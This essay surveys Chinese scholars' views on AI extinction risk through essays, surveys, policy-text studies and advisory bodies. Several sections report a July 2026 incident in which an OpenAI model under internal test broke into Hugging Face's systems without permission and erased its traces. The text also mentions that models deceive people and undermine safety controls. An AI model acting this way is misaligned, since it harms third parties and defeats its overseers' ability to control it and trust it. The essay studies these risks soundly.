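Di Dongsheng, an international relations scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks Americans may have the wrong goal in AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay from September 2025, he compares their approach to the Daoist pursuit of immortality. He writes that Americans expect general-purpose models to reach sudden enlightenment and become godlike, and that they fear China will get there first and hope to win the rivalry by getting there themselves. China prefers specialised systems that bring practical returns. Di considers American AI companies badly overvalued, much like internet companies in the late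 1990s. He often talks to officials at the planning commission and the Foreign Ministry, so some of them have probably heard this argument.

People who think superintelligence is a mirage will see little point in warnings about it. Di nevertheless expects AI to disrupt the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and he fears mass unemployment and a society divided between those who control AI and those under its control. Such a division, if permanent, could itself count as an existential catastrophe.

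His contrast between the two countries fits their governments fairly well. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, reports that Washington sometimes talks of a "race to AGI" while Beijing is more interested in industrial uses. The contrast fits the leading Chinese laboratories less well. Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI. In July Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told employees that the company would focus on such systems for the next two years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint.

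Tang signed the Venice statement of 2024, and Zhang Peng, his company's chief executive, signed both the Beijing red lines and the call to prohibit superintelligence. Yet their company is now working towards AI that improves itself, which the red lines would prohibit unless people stay involved at every stage. Tang and Zhang may think of self-improvement as well short of superintelligence. Tang also promised to spend billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions.

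Di's own strategy has risks too. He wants China to spread cheap open-source AI through developing countries as fast as possible, at a loss if necessary. If Zeng is right that current AI makes unpredictable mistakes, the danger grows as more hospitals and power stations connect to it.

### The Fudan report on superintelligence

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai, led by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng, takes superintelligence far more seriously than Di does. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the risk from artificial superintelligence (ASI) as "existential". They cite the pause letter and the October 2025 superintelligence statement as signs of growing concern, and think laws, institutions and engineering alone cannot meet the challenge.

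Yang and colleagues, however, use "existential" mainly to mean that superintelligence would change what it is to live as a human being. For example, people might live comfortably but let AI make every serious decision, and gradually forget how to make one themselves. Yang and colleagues want ethics to deal with this sort of change, which could happen without anyone dying. Readers who search Chinese texts for the word "existential" could easily mistake this usage for a prediction of extinction.

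The group criticises three common assumptions. The first is that AI progresses smoothly from narrow systems through AGI to superintelligence. The second is that people can manage AI by sorting systems into levels, as Google DeepMind does with six levels from "No AI" to "Superhuman". The third is that AI is just a tool, which the group calls short-sighted because the distinctive risk of advanced AI comes from the ways it differs from a tool. Their view conflicts with Gong's confidence that an engineering system would remain controllable.

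Their remedy is a kind of contract between people and machines, and it would work in three steps:

1. The system watches for conflicts between the ethical rules that apply to it.
2. When it finds one, it uses a four-valued logic to record the conflict without forcing an answer. In the usual version of such a logic, a statement can be true, false, both or neither.
3. It suspends the action and leaves the decision to people.

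A hospital robot might have to respect a patient's privacy and also keep the family informed. If the daughter asked for a test result, sharing it would be both right and wrong under those rules, so the robot would wait for a doctor.

This could work for a machine that recognises conflicts and reports them honestly, but loss of control is dangerous because a machine might do neither. Yang and colleagues also point out that a state that joins an alliance out of necessity may leave once it is powerful enough. They hope a contract with a more positive basis will avoid this problem. But a superintelligence would be the most powerful party to any contract, and they need to explain better why it would stay.

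### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 partly tests the main objections to extinction warnings. While OpenAI was testing an AI model internally, the model acted without permission and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The science writer Fang Shimin briefly describes the incident in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* (2026). The model erased the traces of its activity, and OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until Hugging Face discovered it.

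Fang says people who think AI poses major dangers now cite the attack as an example. The attack is a single case, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often that will happen.

### Whether machines can have goals of their own

Wang Weiguang, a Marxist philosopher who heads the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives the most confident argument that AI will stay under control. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*, translates an article that Wang based on talks in April and July 2026. Wang argues that human thought grows out of social life and practical activity, while AI has no such history and no awareness of itself as a subject. He thinks AI can greatly surpass human thought and replace it in more and more tasks, but will hardly ever replace it completely. He writes that people are able to create AI and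 "will surely also be capable of controlling it".

The conclusion doesn't follow, because people often create things they cannot control. In 1957 African bees escaped from a breeding experiment in Brazil, and nobody could stop their hybrid descendants from spreading as far as the United States. Self-awareness isn't necessary for pursuing a goal either, since a chess program defends its king without knowing what a king is.

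Evidence about behaviour therefore bears on this objection more directly than evidence about consciousness. Wang's confidence would seem more justified if AI agents became much more capable over several years and still reliably stayed within the limits people set. It seems less justified when agents take harmful steps nobody requested and persist despite obstacles.

Chinese scientists who worry about AI can accept most of Wang's premises. Zeng also believes that AI understands nothing, and he considers it dangerous for that reason. In 2025, Yao and his colleagues pointed to signs that existing systems deceive people and undermine safety controls. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told the Global Times that some models had already shown they could carry out attacks on their own, and that further advances could put critical infrastructure at risk. His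 company sells safety services, so he has an interest in saying this, but the July attack supports his claim.

The attack counts against Wang's view in one respect, because the model adopted a goal that nobody had authorised, breaking into Hugging Face. It may have done so to serve a larger goal that came from people, such as doing well in the test. An unwanted goal that serves a human one can still do serious damage, and the usual warnings about loss of control are mainly about such goals. But the incident gives no sign that AI agents want power for its own sake or could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

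Fang's position is between Wang's and the signatories'. He thinks people who expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity have read too much science fiction, since present AI is not truly intelligent. But he thinks AI could escape control and cause a disaster, and that this is becoming more likely as AI learns to program itself. His position fits the July attack well but is weaker as a forecast, because the limits of present AI do not show what future AI will be able to do.

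### Whether the danger is too distant

Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the *Wall Street Journal* that a threat to human existence seemed remote. Their models still trail American ones by months or more, and Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are further ahead. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

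The gap of months between American and Chinese AI is a weak reason for calm, because Chinese companies could match a January release from an American company before the end of the year. When Anthropic released Mythos, which finds security flaws automatically, the Chinese government urged domestic companies to match it. Z.ai said in August 2026 that it had done so.

The objection is stronger if it means that even the American models are decades away from superintelligence. The best evidence would be how much of the work of building new AI still depends on people. Fang notes that self-improvement still requires human judgement. If AI took over routine programming but the need for that judgement stopped shrinking for several years, the sceptics would have a good case.

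In Hong Kong, by contrast, Xue said that recursive self-improvement was no longer theoretical and had begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report in Turkish. The other panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with it, so when Gao and Gong rejected a slowdown, it was not on the grounds that self-improvement was far off. Xue did not ask for a slowdown either, and preferred continuous attention to how models behave. This is in slight tension with Zeng's claim that Xue joined the call to prohibit superintelligence, though someone could oppose building superintelligence without wanting to slow the earlier steps.

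The July attack shows that people can already lose control of an AI system, at least for a while, but it provides very little evidence about whether or when superintelligence will arrive.

### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Di's fear of unemployment and Zhang Linghan's wish to separate immediate risks from uncertain ones both support this objection. The government seems to have similar priorities. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate nightmare is that AI will help people tear society apart.

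The objection is reasonable because expertise is scarce. If a ministry has twenty AI specialists and assigns ten to superintelligence, only ten remain to deal with fraud and lost jobs. Staff lists and budgets could show whether this happens. Sheehan's account of China's internet regulator suggests that this trade-off is avoidable, since the regulator added both psychological harm and loss of control to its older work on content in about two years.

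Zeng would reply that present and future dangers often have the same cause, such as unpredictable errors. The July attack was both a present harm and a loss of control, and the same precautions would help with both. Better isolation of the model would probably have protected Hugging Face, and would matter even more with a stronger model.

Gong's proposal for mandatory incident reports would also serve both purposes. After the September 2026 summit, China and the United States announced a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents, and Gong wants them to agree on which incidents to report. If they report only incidents that cause deaths or heavy financial losses, they could miss events like the July attack, which are useful mainly as early warnings.

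The objection is harder to answer when a remedy helps with only one kind of risk. For example, a ban on superintelligence would not help a clerk who has already lost a job to an existing model.

### Whether the warnings serve American interests

Gong's remark about vested interests is a mild form of a common suspicion. China's Foreign Ministry called American appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering", and Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* ridiculed American anxieties. Critics can point to Amodei's September essay, in which he called for a slower pace but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world and that the United States should keep restricting chip exports to slow China down. His company was preparing to go public at the time.

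The terms of a slowdown determine who would benefit. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead. If everyone stops for six months, their lead stays the same. If only the Americans stop, it shrinks to three months. If everyone stops and China also has trouble getting chips, the lead probably grows. Chinese scholars therefore have good reason to ask about the terms before they support a slowdown.

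One test is whether people who call for restraint make sacrifices themselves. Amodei says Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security problems, and Altman says OpenAI slowed down "at a real competitive cost". Outside inspectors could check both claims. Even if both are true, Anthropic's delay is only modest evidence of sacrifice, because fixing security problems is partly in a company's own interest.

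The American government has not acted as if the warnings served its interests. Sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* notes that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he did not want to lose the lead to China. An American plot also would not explain why Huang and Yao have raised the subject with Chinese audiences.

Even a selfish motive wouldn't make a warning false. According to Fang, the head of Hugging Face thinks people exaggerate the dangers of AI, even though his company was the victim in July. He compared AI developers who talk about danger to an air-conditioner salesman who talks about global warming. The salesman has a motive, but the climate is still warming.

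The July attack embarrassed OpenAI, and its victim discovered it first, so it is hard to see as publicity. A large American developer could still use it to argue that only companies with the most secure computers should build such models, which would exclude many of its competitors. Dong Ting's warning about who defines the risk applies to that argument even though the attack was real.

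## Surveys and document comparisons

A few dozen Chinese scholars have publicly warned of extinction from AI or publicly dismissed the idea, but many thousands of people in China study or build AI. Surveys could show how many of the others share the worry, but researchers have run few in China, and none of the three main ones used a random sample of Chinese AI experts.

Zeng Yi helped to run two of the three surveys. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) surveyed scholars, engineers and members of the public about "strong AI", which covered both AGI and superintelligence. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) reports a quick poll by Zeng and colleagues on the pause letter, which he had just signed. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li,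 2024) covered students at China's two most prestigious universities.

| | Strong AI survey | Pause letter survey | Student survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May to July 2021 | Within a week of the letter, to 4 April 2023 | 18 to 20 April 2024 |
| Valid replies | 1,032 | 566 | 1,028 |
| Who answered | 29% AI scholars and engineers, 33% from other academic fields, 38% from other jobs | People in AI and other fields, from most provinces | 510 students at Tsinghua, 518 at Peking University |
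| Recruitment | Public link, shared with contacts on WeChat; some experts by invitation | Anonymous online questionnaire | Online forums open only to each university's students; 3 to 20 yuan for taking part |

### Dangerous but worth developing

Zeng and Sun asked 1,032 people whether strong AI would pose existential risks to humans, and 68 per cent said yes. They also asked whether people should develop strong AI, and 77 per cent said yes. At least 45 per cent of respondents must therefore have said yes to both questions.

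Respondents can hold both views without contradicting themselves. Those in favour expected strong AI to raise productivity, help prevent natural disasters and take over dangerous work, and about 69 per cent of all respondents thought it could live in harmony with people. AI researchers elsewhere also combine hope and fear. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers from many countries, in which 68 per cent thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that 68 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

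The respondents closest to what people usually mean by "Chinese experts" were 63 holders of academic honours, such as fellows of the national computing and AI societies. Of those who answered, 72 per cent saw an existential risk and 79 per cent favoured development. The risk figure is slightly higher than for the whole sample, but in a group this small the difference is about two answers. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences, of whom there were only about 55, were the least keen on development, at 64 per cent.

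A "yes" to the question about risk, like a signature on the extinction statement, doesn't show how large someone thinks the risk is. The question is also conditional on strong AI existing, so a person who thinks nobody will build it could still say yes.

Asked when strong AI would appear, 89 per cent of the respondents chose one of the dates offered, which included "after 2120", and 2050 was the most popular choice. Corvino and Li misreport this as around 90 per cent believing that it would appear only after 2120, which makes Chinese respondents seem to think strong AI is a century away. The mistake is understandable, because Zeng and Sun's own summary is confusingly worded.

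### Views on a pause

In the 2023 poll, 27 per cent supported a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6 per cent wanted to halt all research on large models. A further 31 per cent were opposed, and 30 per cent thought a pause would have no effect. Some supporters feared that AI would enslave or destroy humanity. Some opponents and doubters thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and others dismissed the letter as "just a show".

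People who worked on large models had the most to lose from a halt, and 46 per cent of them opposed it. But 81 per cent of them, and 91 per cent of all respondents, wanted every large model used in public-facing services to follow a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance. This is good evidence that even developers accepted the principle of binding rules, but weak evidence of support for any particular rule, because the question did not specify the framework's contents or cost.

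A year later, 35 per cent of the students supported a six-month pause on large-scale AI and 43 per cent opposed it. Despite the apparent rise in opposition, the two polls can't show a trend, because the students had no option for saying that a pause would not work. Anyone who thought so probably had to choose "disagree" or stay neutral.

### What the students feared

Only 17 per cent of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64 per cent disagreed. The 17 per cent is far below the 68 per cent in Zeng and Sun's survey, but the two surveys asked different questions. Zeng and Sun asked about the dangers of strong AI. Corvino and Li asked how worried the students were that AI could become a threat, and only half the students thought AI would ever be more intelligent than humans. A student who doubted that superintelligence would ever exist could consider it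 very dangerous and still not worry about it. Corvino and Li also reported the answers to their "how worried" question as agreement and disagreement, so it is hard to know exactly what the 64 per cent were rejecting.

The students also ranked the risks of AI by how much each concerned them. Surveillance and loss of privacy came first, with 27 per cent of first choices. Existential risk had the second most first choices but fell to third, behind misinformation, when Corvino and Li also counted the lower rankings. This suggests that opinion on existential risk was more divided, with some students ranking it first and many others ranking it low.

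The students ranked misaligned AI last among five possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last in a similar 2023 poll, so the low ranking is not unique to Chinese respondents. A student could rank AI last and still think it quite likely to kill everyone, though the students' answers about how worried they were suggest that few did.

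Most of the students (60.7 per cent) also disagreed with the statement that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26 per cent agreed. Some of those who disagreed may have expected AI to be unsafe even with cooperation, so the share who trusted cooperation to make AI safe may be lower.

Eighty-five per cent also wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. Both answers match official policy, and the students had supplied their WeChat IDs to receive payment. Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the authorities may have affected the replies. They also point out that support for regulation was high in American polls, where respondents had less to fear.

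### Who chooses to answer

People with strong opinions about AI are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Suppose that half of 1,000 people see an existential risk, and that a fifth of those who see it reply, compared with a tenth of the rest. The researchers would receive 100 replies from people who see the risk and 50 from people who don't. They would report that 67 per cent see it, which is close to Zeng and Sun's figure, when the true share is 50 per cent.

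Nobody knows whether this happened in 2021. Zeng's contacts on WeChat may have been unusually worried about AI, but Huang Tiejun, who wanted AGI to arrive, helped reach the organisations that invited the honoured experts. The two influences could have raised the figures for both risk and development.

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard University gave AI a median chance of about 50 per cent of causing extinction or a similarly severe loss of power for humanity. AI researchers had answered a nearly identical question in 2023 with a median of 5 per cent. People who attend such a talk are not typical, though the slightly different wording, the multiple-choice format and the progress of AI in the two years between the surveys may also explain some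 of the gap.

The 2023 figure comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. To reduce selection bias, the group invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It published the latest results in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 replies. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power had risen to 10 per cent, and a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

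These figures are the best available on what AI researchers in general believe, despite a response rate of 10 per cent. But the headline results combine all countries, so they don't show whether researchers in China gave higher or lower numbers than those elsewhere. A breakdown by birthplace or nationality wouldn't fully settle this, since many Chinese scientists work abroad. There seems to be no comparable survey of Chinese experts from 2025 or 2026.

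### How a few voices can fill a collection

Some writers have studied published texts instead of surveying people. In 2024, Wasil and Durgin searched for public statements on extreme AI risk from both countries. For China, they began with the usual Chinese term for AGI and added terms they found while searching, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized statements by officials and by senior academics likely to advise officials. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security, and did not try to cover the debate about how likely such risks are.

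Their section on safety in China has seven quotations. Three come from a single standards document, and two of those are about forbidden content. The other four come from scholars and are all alarming. Zhang Ya-Qin compares AI to nuclear technology and wonders whether it would have been better never to discover uranium. Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist at Guangzhou University, warns of disaster if AI ever harms people to defend its "right to survive". The other two are Zeng's remark about ants and a quotation from a Peking University paper on an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself.

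An invented example shows why four alarmed scholars out of four reveal almost nothing about how common the alarm is. Suppose 10,000 academics in China work on AI, and 100 of them fear extinction:

1. Twenty of the 100 are famous, and each has made five public statements about it. The other 80 have said nothing in public.
2. Of the 9,900 who don't fear extinction, 50 have each written one article calling the fear exaggerated. The rest never mention the subject.
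3. A search for "existential risk" finds 150 texts, and 100 of them are alarmed.
4. The researcher keeps only texts that acknowledge the risk. Now every text is alarmed, although only one academic in a hundred is.

Now suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 fear extinction, but the same 20 are still the only ones who say so, and the same 50 sceptics write their articles. The search would find the same 150 texts, so a reader couldn't tell from them whether one per cent or 60 per cent of Chinese academics were worried.

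Wasil and Durgin describe their method as subjective and not comprehensive. They attribute fears of existential risk to "some influential minority" of Chinese scholars, which is a sensible guess, but their method can't show that it is a minority. The collection does show that prominent people in both countries have described similar dangers, which was its main purpose. For a diplomat looking for someone to talk to, a few influential people may matter more than the average opinion.

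### Coding policy texts

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, used a more systematic method. They gathered 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, mostly from a digital policy database, a Concordia AI report and leading AI companies. They read each text line by line in its original language and labelled 430 passages by the risk or form of governance they concerned. Two researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and discussed any differences until they reached a consensus.

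| Overlap | Risks | Forms of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; deliberate attempts to make systems fail |
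| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The moderate score for dangerous capabilities combines risks with different levels of overlap. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong overlap on help with chemical and biological weapons. On self-replication and escape from human control, they found some Chinese concern but far more discussion in the American texts. This difference matters for existential risk, but someone who read only the summary could conclude that the two countries moderately agreed on loss of control.

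The choice of texts probably explains part of the gap. The American company documents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which write about dangerous capabilities more than most developers do. The Chinese sample covered a wider range of companies and predated the September 2024 framework in which China's standards committee returned to long-term risks. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many from an order by President Biden that has since been rescinded, so American concern may look more settled than it was.

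Siddiqui and colleagues left out think-tank reports and international declarations because they wanted to know what each country writes for its own audience. This is reasonable, but it excludes all the joint statements that Yao and the others signed, so it is the study's most important choice for the question of what Chinese scholars think. Apart from two draft laws by Chinese legal scholars, the study focuses on official and company texts. It is therefore mainly about the positions of governments and companies, and it would be wrong to cite it as evidence that Chinese scholars are unconcerned about loss of control.

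### Claims about "Chinese experts"

Some prominent Chinese experts fear that AI could cause extinction, as their signatures show. The only evidence that most Chinese experts share this fear is the 2021 survey, but the honoured experts in it were answering a question about strong AI and did not say how likely they thought a disaster was. No survey supports the claim that most Chinese experts expect extinction.

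The surveys also do not show that Chinese experts worry less than American ones. The usual comparison is between the 17 per cent of Chinese students who thought AI could threaten the human race and the 44 per cent of American adults who told the pollster YouGov in 2023 that extinction from AI was very or somewhat likely. Neither sample consists of experts, and the two differ in age and education as well as nationality. The wording of the question also affects the results, as another pollster got lower estimates than YouGov when it asked Americans about extinction within 10 or 50 years.

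The surveys better support a more modest claim, that the educated Chinese people who answered them were hopeful about AI and also wanted rules for it. In 2023, 86 per cent of respondents expected large models to have a positive effect on society, and in 2024, 80 per cent of the students thought AI would do more good than harm. Support for regulation was at least as high in both surveys. The sceptics who put development first could fairly cite the optimism, and the signatories could cite the demand for rules.

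All these results reflect opinion at the time they were collected. Zeng and Sun's respondents answered more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and the students answered more than two years before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. The median estimate among AI researchers worldwide doubled between October 2023 and December 2024. Chinese opinion may have changed as much since 2021, in either direction.

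## Advisory bodies, their members and their texts

Lists of official advisers help show whether the scholars who fear extinction have any standing with the government, since a ministry or some other authority has usually chosen the names. Surveys can't show this. The science ministry set up two such groups for AI. Of the seven people on its committee for governing AI in 2019, four later signed a text that warns of extinction or existential risk. Of the 27 people it appointed in 2017 to advise on developing AI, only Xue Lan, who was also on the governance committee, signed one.

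### The expert committee on AI governance

The Ministry of Science and Technology established the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee in early 2019, with Xue as chair. It was to study policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), which introduces the committee's first text. The other academics were Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun, the political scientist Gao Qiqi and Li Renhan of Shanghai University. Two members worked in industry at the time: Zhou Bowen at the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi at Megvii, a facial recognition company. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, called the committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government". That greatly overstates its position, since it advises a ministry and can't make binding rules.

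Xue, Zeng, Huang and Gao Qiqi are the four who later signed. None of them did so until March 2023, four years after joining the committee, so the ministry can't have picked them for that. It probably wanted people who already thought about AI governance and had foreign contacts, and foreign organisers looking for Chinese signatories would have wanted much the same people.

The committee published eight principles on 17 June 2019. Most concern familiar matters such as fairness, privacy and the sharing of benefits. The fifth presents control as something engineers improve over time. Under it, AI systems should keep becoming more transparent, reliable and controllable, and "gradually" become possible to audit and trace.

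The eighth principle, on agile governance, ends by calling for continued research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" and for ensuring that AI always develops in a direction that benefits society. Less than three weeks earlier, the Beijing AI Principles, with Zeng as lead drafter, had encouraged research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Zeng also sat on the committee, so he may well have brought the idea with him. But the eighth principle does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and "increasingly advanced AI" could refer either to superintelligence or to routine improvements in existing software.

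This is about the closest the public record comes to showing that a scholar's concern reached an official committee's text, and the link is still only a guess. Other groups published similar lists the same year, so a shared phrase doesn't establish who persuaded whom. An industry alliance published a draft pledge on 31 May, and Fu Ying led work on another set of principles in 2019, which included the idea that AI should be safe and controllable.

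### The 2021 norms

The committee's next text, the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, was much firmer about control than its 2019 text, which had asked for steady improvement. The committee released the norms on 25 September 2021 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. Their goal, as quoted in South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines*, is to "make sure that artificial intelligence is always under the control of humans".

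The science ministry's notice presents the norms as a more detailed version of the 2019 principles. The norms contain six basic requirements and 18 specific ones, and they cover anyone who manages, researches, supplies or uses AI. Managing includes planning, writing laws and standards, allocating resources and supervising, so on paper the norms also apply to the officials who regulate AI.

But no one has to obey the norms. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) points out that the document doesn't specify how anyone would enforce them or mention punishments. A company that built an AI nobody could control would violate the norms but face no penalty under them. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank Merics, told the South China Morning Post that China was opting for a "heavy-handed model". That describes this text poorly, though it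 may have been true of Chinese technology policy in 2021, when regulators were also writing binding rules for recommendation algorithms.

The committee was also probably not thinking mainly of superintelligence. The ministry's notice names privacy, prejudice, discrimination and fairness as the public concerns the drafters considered. In an interview on Tsinghua's website, Xue explained that small problems with a new technology, if ignored, can build up until the whole of society opposes it and it can't develop further. He compared innovation and governance to two wheels that move AI forward together. A person who fears a public backlash and a person who fears an AI takeover could both accept a sentence about human control, which may be why a committee of academics and executives could agree on it.

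The committee most likely still exists but has had little to do since other agencies took the lead on AI rules. An undated Tsinghua biography still lists Xue as its chairman, and Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) calls Zeng a board member, but Singer and colleagues put Xue's chairmanship in the past tense in June 2025. The committee seems to have published no major text since the norms. Zeng's membership therefore shows that the ministry wanted his advice in 2019, but not that it asks for it now.

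### The strategic committee and the ethics commission

The New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, which had only one signatory among its members, is older and more prestigious. The science ministry announced it in November 2017, a few months after the State Council issued its AI plan. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists all 27 members. Seventeen, including the committee's head, Pan Yunhe, belonged to China's national academies of science or engineering, and five came from industry. Xue, Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning were also members.

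The minister-designate said that the committee would advise on "major deployments" in AI. Min Wanli, a member from industry, told a business newspaper that it would guide the government on AI, particularly on developing the industry. A committee with this purpose would naturally attract people who build things. The lack of signatories among its members could reflect their age and field as much as their views on extinction risk, and few of them may ever have been invited to sign.

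CSET found media reports of only two events that the whole committee attended: the launch and a February 2019 conference with an office that represents 15 ministries and commissions. Smaller groups may have met more often. But 27 busy people who rarely all meet probably make few decisions together, and each member may benefit more from the contacts.

Two of the members have lectured the Politburo on AI. Gao Wen spoke at its first study session on the subject, in October 2018, and Zheng at its second, in April 2025. Both are eminent enough to have been invited even if they hadn't served on the committee. Gao puts development first, while Zheng has warned of losing control of AI. A scholar with that worry can therefore reach the leadership without signing international statements, although no public record shows that Zheng mentioned it to the Politburo.

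China also has a national commission on the ethics of science and technology, which covers medicine and the life sciences as well as AI. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists Zeng as a board member of an "AI Ethics Sub-Committee", presumably this commission's AI group. The Party's 2023 reorganisation placed the commission under the Central Science and Technology Commission, so the seat could bring Zeng closer to the leadership than his older seat at the ministry does. But outsiders can see very little of what the group does.

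### The contest to become China's AI safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a newer kind of body, which its founders created partly to give foreigners someone to talk to. Singer and colleagues give the fullest account of it, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. This method was sensible because CnAISDA had published almost nothing, but the study doesn't attribute its claims to named interviewees, so readers have to trust the researchers' judgement about who wanted the institute and why.

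Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China took part and signed the summit's declaration. Its delegation consisted of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). In May 2024 a group of countries agreed in Seoul to connect their institutes in a network. China had no such institute at the time and was not part of the group.

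That June, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), Max Tegmark's remarks prompted several Chinese panellists to say that they would welcome a Chinese institute. In July the Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, and some people took this as a hint that an institute was coming. Several groups then seem to have tried to become it:

- Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September his Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance was launched, and he gave a speech at the UN with a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to the foreign institutes.
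- A group in Shanghai with a similar name to Zeng's institute had started in July.
- Websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. One used the Chinese name that CnAISDA now has, but named no people or organisations.

In November 2024 the international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting, in San Francisco, with ten members. Some Chinese experts joined individual sessions, but China was not a member. DigiChina reports three explanations that observers offered privately. Chinese bureaucracy may have been too slow, the organisers may have preferred like-minded countries, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. These explanations are compatible, and DigiChina doesn't choose between them.

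The solution was a coalition, so that nobody had to pick a winner. Its eight founding members, which Concordia AI sorts by type, are:

- Three universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University, and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng is a professor.
- Three state-backed laboratories: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads.
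- Two think tanks under the industry ministry: CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development) and CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology).

Neither Zeng's Beijing institute nor its Shanghai counterpart is on the list, but CnAISDA's website names Zeng among its experts. The association's Chinese name also means exactly the same as the name on his slide in September. Either he already knew what others were planning or they adopted the name he had used. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, which suggests that Yao, Xue and their colleagues gained the most from the arrangement.

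Unlike the other members, CCID has little connection to AI safety. It provides services to industry bodies and does some work for the arms industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle administration, or to represent development in an association otherwise made up of people who care about safety. If the second guess is right, the founders chose the membership to reflect the official balance between development and safety.

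### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA introduced itself publicly on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the French government's AI summit. Xue chaired the meeting and described the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads, reported on the event in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). More than 150 people registered on site, and more than 140,000 watched online.

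The Chinese speakers were fairly restrained, at least in this account. Yao said that AI brings many risks and challenges and called for international cooperation. Tang Jie, the co-founder of Z.ai, hoped for steady development that is safe, controllable and free of hallucinations (false statements that language models make up). Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua, said that the purpose of security was to create good conditions for innovation and that it shouldn't be an excuse to sacrifice development. Two foreign speakers went furthest. Tegmark warned of existential risks from uncontrolled systems, and Duncan Cass-Beggs of a Canadian think tank spoke of losing control of the most advanced AI. Yao had used far stronger language in Shanghai seven months earlier, so either he adapted to the occasion or the institute left it out of its summary.

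### Which comes first, safety or development

The association's English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. That would fit the suspicion that Chinese concern about AI is partly for show.

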